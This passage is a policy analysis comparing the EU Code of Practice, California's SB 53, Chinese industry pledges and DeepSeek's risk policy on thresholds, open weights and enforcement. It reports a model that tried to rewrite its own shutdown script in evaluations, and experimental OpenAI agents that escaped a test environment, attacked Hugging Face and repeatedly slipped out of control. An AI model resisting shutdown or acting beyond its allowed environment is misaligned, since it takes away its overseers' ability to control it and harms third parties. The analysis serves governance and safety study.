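The Code also covers internal use, at least for some models. Measure 4.2 applies to use as well as release, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes. A signatory therefore can't keep running a model with unacceptable risks, even one it hasn't sold to anyone.

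Deciding which internal models count is difficult. As METR points out, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. METR interprets the safety duties as covering models that a company has deployed or will deploy in the EU. A company that never planned to sell a model in Europe could argue that the duties don't apply, however powerful the model is. California's law doesn't have this gap, because its compute threshold applies as soon as training begins.

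Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy, including the one by 程, mention no rule for models that the company does not release. This gap is odd because DeepSeek counts a model that improves AI systems on its own as a form of loss of control. A developer is likely to see that behaviour internally before anyone asks for approval to release the model.

### Open weights

SB 53 treats publishing weights like any other release, so it doesn't require a separate test of the model as downloaders will receive it. A developer could test the model with filters in place, summarise those results, and then publish the weights without the filters, unless it had committed to stricter testing in its own framework.

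DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models, and Concordia published the results in November 2026. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% without them. A developer that tested only the filtered service would have reported less than a third of the rate that someone running the weights on their own hardware could expect.

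DeepSeek addresses this problem by testing without filters. The Code's rule is less specific to open weights but covers a more determined attacker, who may retrain the model. A careful developer would prepare for both missing filters and retraining. The 2024 commitments call only for suitable precautions with open-source releases.

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy also considers benefits, weighing possible misuse against the help that open weights give to defenders, who can run a model on their own machines and build safety tools with it. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, since companies can use the same skills as criminals to find flaws in their own systems and repair them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because defences against them take longer to build.

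### Absolute and relative thresholds

A threshold is absolute if it depends on what a model can do or how much harm it could cause, and relative if it depends on how the model compares with other models. DeepSeek uses relative thresholds for its three levels and absolute ones for its red lines.

The numbers in SB 53 only define which risks a framework must cover, although they make it look like the most absolute of the four texts. If one developer thinks its model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to an incident with 60 deaths, and another puts the chance at 1 in 5, both must address the risk in their frameworks, but the law doesn't require either to stop. According to CSIS, earlier American bills set the threshold at 100 deaths, until the final text of SB 53 lowered it to 50 and bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts followed.

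Each company chooses its own tiers under the Code, but the tiers are absolute in form because they must describe capabilities. The Code also contains relative rules, so the contrast between China and the West is only partial. A company may skip outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, and it need not meet the minimum for weight security if anyone can already download a more capable model. The second rule also appears in METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of a framework based on the Code.

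The weight-security rule follows the same logic as DeepSeek's L1. The rule on outside evaluators is stricter about which models can be used for comparison. Any recent reference model must have had a full assessment of its own, so a company can't approve a second model by comparing it with a first, and then a third by comparing it with the second. DeepSeek's open-weight reference model only has to be available for download, even if nobody checked whether it was safe to publish.

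Relative thresholds are easier to apply. A developer can already run the same tests on its own model and its rivals' models, but nobody can directly measure how many hospitals a model would help to attack.

But a model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous. In *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. If the best open-weight model can already guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a slightly weaker one may be able to do so too. A relative threshold can also be too strict. If every model is bad at biology, the least bad one is still at the frontier, and DeepSeek's policy would require the company to do a red-line analysis before publishing it, even though it couldn't help anyone make a weapon.

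### From test scores to risk

Absolute thresholds have a different weakness. They require someone to work out how much harm a given capability would cause, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found that company frameworks often leave this step out. It compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk, mainly ISO 31000, which is written for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

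The frameworks were more concrete about AI than the standards. They named particular dangers, set capability thresholds and specified when the company would run its tests, and some included outside testing, which the standards rarely mention. But they often didn't define risk, explain why the company had chosen its thresholds, or show how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. The standards have a well-developed vocabulary for these questions, but they weren't written for frontier AI, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

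A small calculation shows why the missing step matters. Suppose a model doubles an attacker's chance of success, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The expected number of extra attacks is the number of people who try multiplied by the increase in their chance:

- If 100 people try each year, the model adds 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 attacks a year, or one every ten years.
- If 2,000 people try, it adds 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 attacks a year.

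The capability is the same in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of twenty. If a framework sets its threshold at "doubles an attacker's chance of success", readers can't tell which of these risks the company would accept. The calculation also leaves out severity, though an attack might kill five people or five thousand.

The Oxford researchers recommend that companies base each threshold on the severity and likelihood of harm, and use the same scale for different dangers, so that the top level for cyberattacks means roughly as much risk as the top level for weapons. Of the four texts, the Code and DeepSeek's policy come closest to this. A signatory of the Code must justify how it decides that a risk is acceptable, and DeepSeek records how severe and how likely each harm is. SB 53 only requires companies to describe their method, and the 2024 commitments don't cover this.

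CSIS cites 2025 Oxford research as showing that company frameworks largely agree with the Code's measures. This is compatible with the gap in the thresholds, because a framework can cover every measure in the Code and still contain very little about how a score on a hacking test relates to the number of hospitals at risk.

### One model under all four texts

A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to publish the weights in California and the EU. SB 53 applies to it, and it has signed the Code. In this example, it has also signed the 2024 commitments and adopted DeepSeek's policy, so that the Chinese texts can be included.

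The model scores 90 on tests of cyberattack skill, the same as the best closed model, while the best open-weight model scores 75. Testers then switch off the filters and have the model attempt the ten-step attack on a hospital's computers from the earlier example, and it completes eight steps.

SB 53 requires the developer to have already published a framework that describes its thresholds and how it uses test results in release decisions, and to follow that framework. If the developer promised never to publish the weights of a model that can carry out most of an attack on its own, it must withhold them, but if it promised only "appropriate" safeguards, it can probably go ahead. The law itself doesn't forbid the release. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release high-risk models, but CSIS reports that legislators removed the rule.

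The developer may also interpret the law's definition of the risk narrowly. A model that gets stuck after eight of ten steps still needs a person for the other two, so the developer could argue that people would oversee the attack and that the definition doesn't cover it. The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it posts the weights, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If it used the model internally first, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use.

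Under the Code, the AI Office should already have the full text of the developer's framework, including its tiers for cyber offence. Until publication, the developer must protect the weights against criminals and insiders, because nobody can yet download a better model. It must also find independent evaluators, and it probably can't avoid this by claiming that the model is as safe as the best closed one. If a rival made the closed model, the developer is unlikely to know it well enough to support that claim. Even if the closed model is the developer's own, publishing weights gives attackers a way to cause harm that they don't have when a model is behind filters.

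The developer then has to decide whether the residual risk would be acceptable after other people had downloaded the model and retrained it. It must leave a safety margin, because a better tool might supply the last two steps. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer can't publish the weights, though it may be able to sell access through a filtered service if the risk from that service is acceptable. If it does publish, it normally sends the AI Office the model report by the day of release, with all relevant results and samples of the model's answers, and the public may get a summary.

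The December 2024 commitments require the developer to have specialists attack the model, take suitable precautions with the open-source release, and disclose the model's abilities, limits and potential risks. A few accurate paragraphs on the download page would satisfy the disclosure requirement. The commitments do not require the developer to test specifically for cyberattack skill or to withhold the weights because of the result.

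Under DeepSeek's policy, a score equal to the best closed model's puts the developer's model at L3 for cyberattacks. The developer must therefore carry out a red-line analysis and show a safety margin before publishing the weights. With eight of ten steps completed, the margin is thin, and a cautious ethics committee would refuse to approve publication. The developer could still apply for separate approval to offer the model as a hosted service. If it does publish the weights, it must use the model card to confirm the assessment, summarise the results and explain the decision.

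The same test result can therefore lead to publication under two of the texts and point towards withholding the weights under the other two. Withholding isn't certain under those two, because a signatory of the Code that drew its line at nine steps could try to justify publishing at eight, and DeepSeek's policy has no fixed figure for a sufficient margin.

Suppose that a week before the planned release, a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 93. The developer's duties under SB 53 don't change. It still has to judge the risk under the Code, but it could argue that its weaker model adds little risk, and it might no longer have to meet the minimum for weight security. The model fits both L1 and L3 under DeepSeek's rule, because an open-weight model has overtaken the closed ones. The developer would have to choose between an ordinary assessment and the strictest one.

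### Could one document satisfy all four?

A single framework could satisfy all four texts if the developer followed the most demanding one on each point. The developer could start with the Code's requirements, which are the most detailed, and add the topics that SB 53 treats separately, such as its rule for deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report. The developer would then add the comparison with rivals and the separate approval for open weights from DeepSeek's policy, along with a few promises on data security and a named person responsible for safety from the 2024 commitments.

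OpenAI already uses one document as both its SB 53 framework and its public summary for the Code. A later version of METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, from November 2025, also has a section on internal-use risk reports next to its section on the Code's model reports.

The AI Office and the Californian public would still need different versions. The AI Office receives the full text, including any details that would help a thief, and the company would have to redact those details from the version it publishes in California. After changing the framework, the company would have five business days to update the AI Office and 30 days to update the Californian public. The reports on individual models would also remain separate, because the European one is much more detailed.

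A developer also has a legal reason to keep the documents separate. If it copied the tiers and safety margins from its European document into its Californian one, it would have to follow them under California law too.

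## Why do the texts resemble one another?

Four explanations are plausible, and all could be partly true. The texts may derive from the pledge that companies signed at Seoul in 2024. Lawmakers may have written into law what companies already did. Foreign developers may be adjusting to EU law. Companies may also be copying respected rivals to look responsible.

Similar ideas are weak evidence that one text influenced another, because anyone who plans for dangerous models is likely to think of testing them before release. Shared wording, or a shared list in the same order, is much better evidence that one author had read the other.

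### Descent from the Seoul pledge

In January 2025, a month after seventeen Chinese companies signed their safety commitments, Singer concluded that the commitments were probably "directly inspired by Seoul". The Chinese and Seoul texts make similar promises on testing and transparency, and both also promise to use frontier models to solve global challenges. That last promise isn't necessary in a safety pledge, so its presence in both texts is hard to explain without copying.

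The Chinese drafters seem to have borrowed a list of current best practices that precedes the main Seoul commitments. That list repeats, almost word for word, what seven American companies promised at the White House in July 2023, so the shared material is older than the first frontier safety framework. The Chinese drafters left out the new part of the Seoul text, which was the promise to set thresholds and stop at them.

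In California, too, the requirement for a safety document descends from the Seoul text, but the capability thresholds were added later on expert advice. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July 2025 from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presents the bill as codifying the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and links to the Seoul text. At that point, the bill's list of required contents did not mention capability thresholds. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the committee proposed adding them a week later, on the advice of an expert group that the Governor had convened.

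### From company practice to law

That expert group existed because Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier and much stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Newsom agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols but objected that the bill was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, where Singer works. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around it.

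The table follows four duties through the two bills. The middle column includes the amendments that the Assembly committee proposed in July 2025.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of catastrophic harm was unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer had to publish its reasons | Allowed unless the developer's own framework rules it out |
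| Outside audits | Required | Required every year from 2030 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer had to disclose whether it had this ability | Not among the required topics |
| Supervision | A new state board for frontier models | The Attorney General | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General enforces |

Most of the duties removed from the bill would have let outsiders check or overrule the company. The final law kept the duty to write and publish a safety plan, which the leading developers were already doing. In July, the definition of catastrophic risk covered cyberattacks that a model only assisted, and harm from a whole "scheme, or course of conduct". The final law narrowed the definition by dropping both, but it also lowered the number of casualties required.

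*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The list of positions in the committee's analysis fits that account. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, two industry groups opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of trade associations opposed it unless amended. But lobbying over SB 53 can't explain the largest cut, the loss of the ban on dangerous releases, because that ban was already gone when Wiener announced the expanded bill. The veto of SB 1047 and the experts' preference for disclosure explain it better, although OpenAI and Meta had also opposed SB 1047.

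Companies also helped write the EU Code. Article 56 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draw up codes of practice. Independent experts wrote the drafts and took comments from about a thousand participants. The large developers had better access than most because they also had separate workshops with those experts. Still, the Code goes beyond the companies' existing practices. It requires outside evaluators and a safety margin, and it adds manipulation to the list of risks. It also requires a serious effort to get the best performance out of a model during testing, which several company frameworks do not promise. These additions gave Meta more reason to refuse the Code.

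Chinese developers help write rules too. CSET's translation of a Chinese safety standard for generative AI lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud among the drafting organisations, alongside state institutes and universities. If China ever makes frontier safety frameworks compulsory, the companies that have to write them will probably help decide what they must contain.

### The reach of EU law

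A developer that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to keep two systems. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. OpenAI's single document for California and the EU is a mild example.

DeepSeek's policy may be a more surprising example. Its title uses the EU's term, systemic risk, and its four risks match the four that every signatory of the Code must assess, except that DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The closest match is in the definition of loss of control. 赵 reports that DeepSeek's definition lists self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI. The Code's appendix has the same definition and the same seven items in the same order, after an opening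 item on misalignment with human values. "Self-reasoning" is an odd term, and two authors are unlikely to have chosen it independently. DeepSeek very probably based its definition on the Code or on a text derived from it.

It is still only an inference that EU law caused DeepSeek to write the policy. DeepSeek has not given the EU as a reason, and a company can borrow a good definition without thinking about the regulator that published it. DeepSeek may also have borrowed the wording indirectly, through the Shanghai framework from which it took its red-line categories. Its drafters follow foreign work closely and could have taken the wording from the Code.

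The form of the document is weaker evidence than its wording. DeepSeek called it a "summary", which the Code asks companies to publish in some cases, but a company that keeps its full policy internal would naturally publish a summary anyway. The timing is also ambiguous. The policy appeared four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but ChinaTechNews notes that it also appeared only about a week after Concordia AI's evaluation of a DeepSeek model.

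DeepSeek does have a commercial reason to care about Europe. 张 (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, describes European companies moving to Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and can run locally. One Estonian firm cut its costs by about 92% by switching to a DeepSeek model, and Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into its product-management software. These models became more attractive in June 2026, when American export controls briefly took an Anthropic model offline worldwide and reminded European customers that a foreign supplier could cut them off.

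But European demand has not so far led Chinese developers to sign European codes. By August 2026, about 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no major Chinese model developer had. 张 suggests that these developers face conflicting pressures from two governments, since expanding in Europe could run into Chinese limits on sending frontier model weights abroad. Such a company might well prefer to adopt the substance of a European rule quietly, without signing anything. This would be consistent with DeepSeek's conduct, though simple borrowing could also explain it.

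### Imitation for legitimacy

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike, even when the resemblance doesn't make them work better. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other organisations a company depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy a successful rival. Normative pressure comes from professionals with similar training who carry the same methods from one employer to the next.

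EU law is a coercive pressure, so this account partly overlaps with the explanation from legal reach. Normative pressure is also easy to find. METR advised several companies on their first frameworks and later compared the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran some of its tests on Inspect, software from Britain's AI safety institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Some shared methods are older than AI safety. The European Commission links the Code's division of roles, for example, to practice in other safety-critical industries.

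When people suspect that a framework is for show, they usually have mimetic pressure in mind. Nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, but a company can at least publish what respected companies publish. Investors and officials may then treat the document as a sign of competence. Sarah Sun, who directs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, told DIGITIMES in 2025 that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising.

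In the same report, experts attributed Chinese companies' silence to a fear of eroding market confidence. If they were right, the desire for legitimacy discouraged Chinese companies from publishing at the time, and imitation can't explain DeepSeek's policy unless something changed in the following year. The pressure to publish may have grown. 刘 places the policy among recent safety announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes a growing number of developers building safety systems to match their models' abilities. A company without a framework starts to look careless once every serious rival has one. The evidence for this change is circumstantial, though, and DeepSeek couldn't have copied its rules on open weights from companies that keep their weights private.

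### What each explanation predicts

If the texts derive from a common source, their wording should be similar at first and then diverge, because nothing obliges the parties to revise their versions together. The Chinese industry pledge has already diverged, losing its line on "uncontrollable elements" in 2025. A common source is also no basis for predicting what companies will do, since a company can adopt a commitment without the staff or budget to carry it out.

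If the law codifies existing practice, agreement among the frameworks should last longer, because a company can no longer abandon the practice simply by deciding to. But the commitments that last may be modest, because California's developers could all loosen their frameworks and the texts would still resemble one another.

Of the possible explanations, the reach of EU law gives the strongest grounds for expecting developers to follow their own frameworks, at least for models they sell in Europe. A developer that must defend its risk thresholds to the AI Office has a reason to do what its framework says, whatever its rivals do. This holds only while the office enforces the rules and the European market is worth the effort of complying. A developer could still behave differently with a model it uses only at home.

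If developers copy one another's frameworks to appear legitimate, we should expect their documents to be similar and their conduct to differ. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this in 1977 as decoupling, in which an organisation adopts the formal structure that outsiders expect but keeps it separate from its daily work. Suppose a rival copied the paragraph about the imaginary developer's trial with eighty biology graduates into its own framework. The texts would be identical, but the rival could run the trial with ten volunteers, find nothing statistically convincing, and release its model on schedule.

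A framework adopted for show may still change what a company does. The company may have to hire people to run the tests, and those people will often believe in their work and object when managers ignore it. DeepSeek's ethics committee could develop this way.

### Two readings of China's motives

Sceptics think that Chinese institutions have borrowed the language of frontier safety mainly for foreign audiences. AI Frontiers describes frontier safety as a secondary priority for China, behind development and economic growth. In 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association, which issued the second industry pledge, had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. It also had no Chinese-language website, even though it was meant to influence Chinese developers. DeepSeek did not join the second pledge, and none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had published the framework it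 had promised.

A more hopeful reading is that this borrowing is an early stage of adoption. Singer points out that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Communist Party's own vocabulary, shortly before it joins the international effort. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. An idea with Chinese roots is more likely to last in Chinese policy, so a pledge that resembles the Seoul commitments under another name could be a sign of serious intent. AI Frontiers raises doubts but also argues that good practices can spread through local institutions without a global agreement, and cites Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing as a promising case.

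The industry pledges fit the sceptical reading better, because they are easy to sign and leave out the thresholds. DeepSeek's policy is harder to dismiss because it could oblige a company known for open weights to withhold its best model, which is a large commitment to make for the sake of appearances. However, DeepSeek took the summary offline within a day. In January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul pledge and publish frameworks. Two did sign, but DeepSeek, which never signed, came closer than any other Chinese company to meeting its terms.

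## What stops a company from ignoring or rewriting its framework?

In California, a court can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. The European Commission can impose much larger fines, but for breaking the AI Act, not the framework. China has no specific penalty for breaking a frontier safety pledge. In all three places, a developer can usually rewrite an inconvenient promise legally, and outsiders can seldom check whether the developer kept the promise while it was in force.

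### How California makes promises binding

SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds but requires it to follow the framework it writes. According to METR, a large developer faces penalties for failing to follow its framework, publish or send a required document, or report an incident, and for making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits. The fine depends on how serious the violation is.

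Suppose the imaginary developer has promised a trial with eighty biology graduates before each release, but breaks its framework by releasing a model after a trial with only ten volunteers. If its transparency report states that it followed the framework, the state could charge a second violation, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so the state might argue that ten releases with undersized trials are ten violations. Even ten maximum fines would total only $10 million, or 0.5% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $2 billion.

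Only California's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Customers, competitors and members of the public can't enforce the framework, although someone harmed by a model may be able to sue under other laws.

Breaches of SB 53 are harder to find than to punish, because the law doesn't require an audit. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers. METR explains that any employee based in California may report evidence that their employer has broken SB 53. Staff who assess or manage risks have extra protection if they report a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no rule.

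Critics wanted stronger whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. Vague frameworks weaken the protection further. An engineer can report a clear violation if the company promised a trial with eighty graduates and used ten volunteers, but if it promised only "appropriate" trials, whether it broke that promise is a matter of opinion.

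### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53. The company was OpenAI, which had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, the week before. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

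OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It argued that the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had explained its reading only in the safety report it published with the model.

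Timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. A company that notices an ambiguity in a safety rule can resolve it before a release, when the answer might still delay the product. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the text was ambiguous. However, a court might hesitate to fine a company for a plausible reading of an unclear sentence, and OpenAI could argue that it had clarified the framework rather than changed it.

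The two sides also disagreed about the model. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and staff judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That result makes it harder to accept OpenAI's confidence based on substitute tests, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards.

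The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public charge over the release is known, so the allegation remains untested.

A similar complaint would be harder to bring now, because a watchdog would probably have to identify a broken commitment in OpenAI's newer SB 53 document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which doesn't link its thresholds to particular safeguards.

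### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, though on other legal grounds. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

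The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The last allegation comes close to accusing OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, but internal policies may contain promises that the published framework leaves out.

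The complaint's caption names the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. The older laws also offer remedies that may matter more to OpenAI than SB 53's fines. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

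OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes OpenAI as saying that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint, however, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

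The case has exposed a gap in SB 53's incident reporting. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Yet Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the threshold for reporting to the state. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer may also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack that breaks into servers without hurting anyone can fall outside both categories.

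Much of what the public knows about these incidents therefore came from OpenAI's voluntary statements and from an investigation under ordinary state powers. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of attorneys general argues that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, neither of which requires a safety framework.

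### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting mainly through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can access the model through a programming interface or examine its source code.

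If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding. SB 53 gives Californian officials no comparable power to take a model off the market.

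Article 101 of the AI Act sets the fines. For a provider with worldwide annual turnover *T*, the maximum is the larger of 3% of *T* and €15 million:

- With turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million.
- With turnover of €500 million, the two limits are equal.
- With turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model, or ignores an order to reduce a risk. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

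The EU's fines are much larger than California's, but they are less directly tied to a company's framework. In California, breaking a promise in the framework is itself a violation. In Europe, the Commission enforces the AI Act, and a signatory that departs from its framework could argue that it still meets Article 55 by another method. If the imaginary developer ran its trial with ten volunteers, California would need to prove only that the developer had promised eighty graduates. The Commission would have to show that the smaller trial left the developer short of what the Act requires. The framework still matters in Europe because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

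The Commission has a much better chance of discovering the undersized trial because it receives the unredacted framework and a detailed model report, and can ask for the underlying records. Its staff may not have time to do so, given the complaints about the AI Office's size. So far, the Commission is known only to have asked questions, including those it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents. It has not publicly announced a fine or a recall under these powers.

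### What follows from a broken pledge in China

The Chinese industry's safety commitments carry no legal penalty for companies that break them. The Seoul pledge has no penalty either, so no regulator could punish Zhipu or MiniMax for apparently never publishing the frameworks they promised. The same is true for Western signatories, except where a law now requires what they pledged. In August 2025, British parliamentarians could only publish a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul pledge when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without full safety information.

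Chinese regulators have other ways to act. If a public generative AI service breaks the rules on content, security assessment or filing, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also summon executives for a talk, which often works as a formal warning. China's unfair competition law forbids misleading commercial claims, so a company that advertised safety tests it never ran might be punished for the advertising.

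None of these routes depends on whether a company has kept its pledge. A regulator could suspend a chatbot whose maker had kept every safety commitment, or take no action against a company that had broken them all. This discretion can make Chinese officials more powerful than California's Attorney General, who has to identify a specific violation. But it gives companies little reason to keep a promise that officials don't care about.

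No rule required DeepSeek to explain why it took its policy summary offline, but a large developer that took down its SB 53 framework would violate the law.

### Rewriting a framework lawfully

A company can often change a commitment more easily than it can break one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all revised their frameworks in 2025 or 2026, relaxing some commitments and adding others.

In May 2025, Anthropic revised its security standard to cover fewer kinds of insider who might steal a model's weights. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections. The change may have been reasonable, since it is very hard to stop a skilled employee who already has access, but the timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could achieve by the release date.

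Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause training whenever its protections fell behind its models. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it believes the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe if less careful rivals carried on. In place of that commitment, it promised regular reports on the risks from its models and a public list of safety goals. Outsiders may learn more from these than from the old policy, but the original policy was an if-then commitment because it included the promise to stop.

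Anthropic keeps this policy separate from its SB 53 framework, so the duty to justify material changes did not clearly apply. Anthropic did explain the revision publicly, but apparently by choice. A company can make its best-known promise in a voluntary document, then drop that promise without changing its legally enforceable framework.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks most closely under its Preparedness Framework and planned to address it through usage rules and other policies instead. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control.

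OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its framework, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

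Such clauses have much the same justification and weakness as DeepSeek's lowest risk level. The weakness is that they let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Suppose the imaginary developer requires its filters to withstand four weeks of attack by an outside team, and a rival releases a similar model whose filters last one week. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the developer could reduce its requirement to two weeks and still be more protective than its rival. Another company with a four-week requirement might then relax its own in response. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

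The legal effect of the clause depends on where the company puts it. A competitor clause in an SB 53 framework makes the relaxation part of the plan, so a company that uses the clause has followed its framework. Without the clause, the company would have to change the framework and justify the change within 30 days. If it dropped a test and released a model the next day, the transparency report due on the release date should describe what the company did, which might alert a careful reader before the justification appeared.

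In Europe, a signatory must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable even if a rival is reckless, and the AI Office can question a revised framework once it receives the new text. In China, no law requires a company to give reasons for changing its framework.

### Does SB 53 reward vague promises?

A company can keep its legal risk very low by making vague promises instead of precise ones. ARI argues that a company could even comply with SB 53 by announcing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point to Nolan about how little the law requires.

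Holding companies to their published frameworks may penalize those that make specific promises more than those that make vague ones. If a developer planned to promise testing with eighty graduates, an outside team and four weeks of attacks, its lawyers would sensibly advise it to promise "appropriate testing" instead, or to move the detail into a voluntary document.

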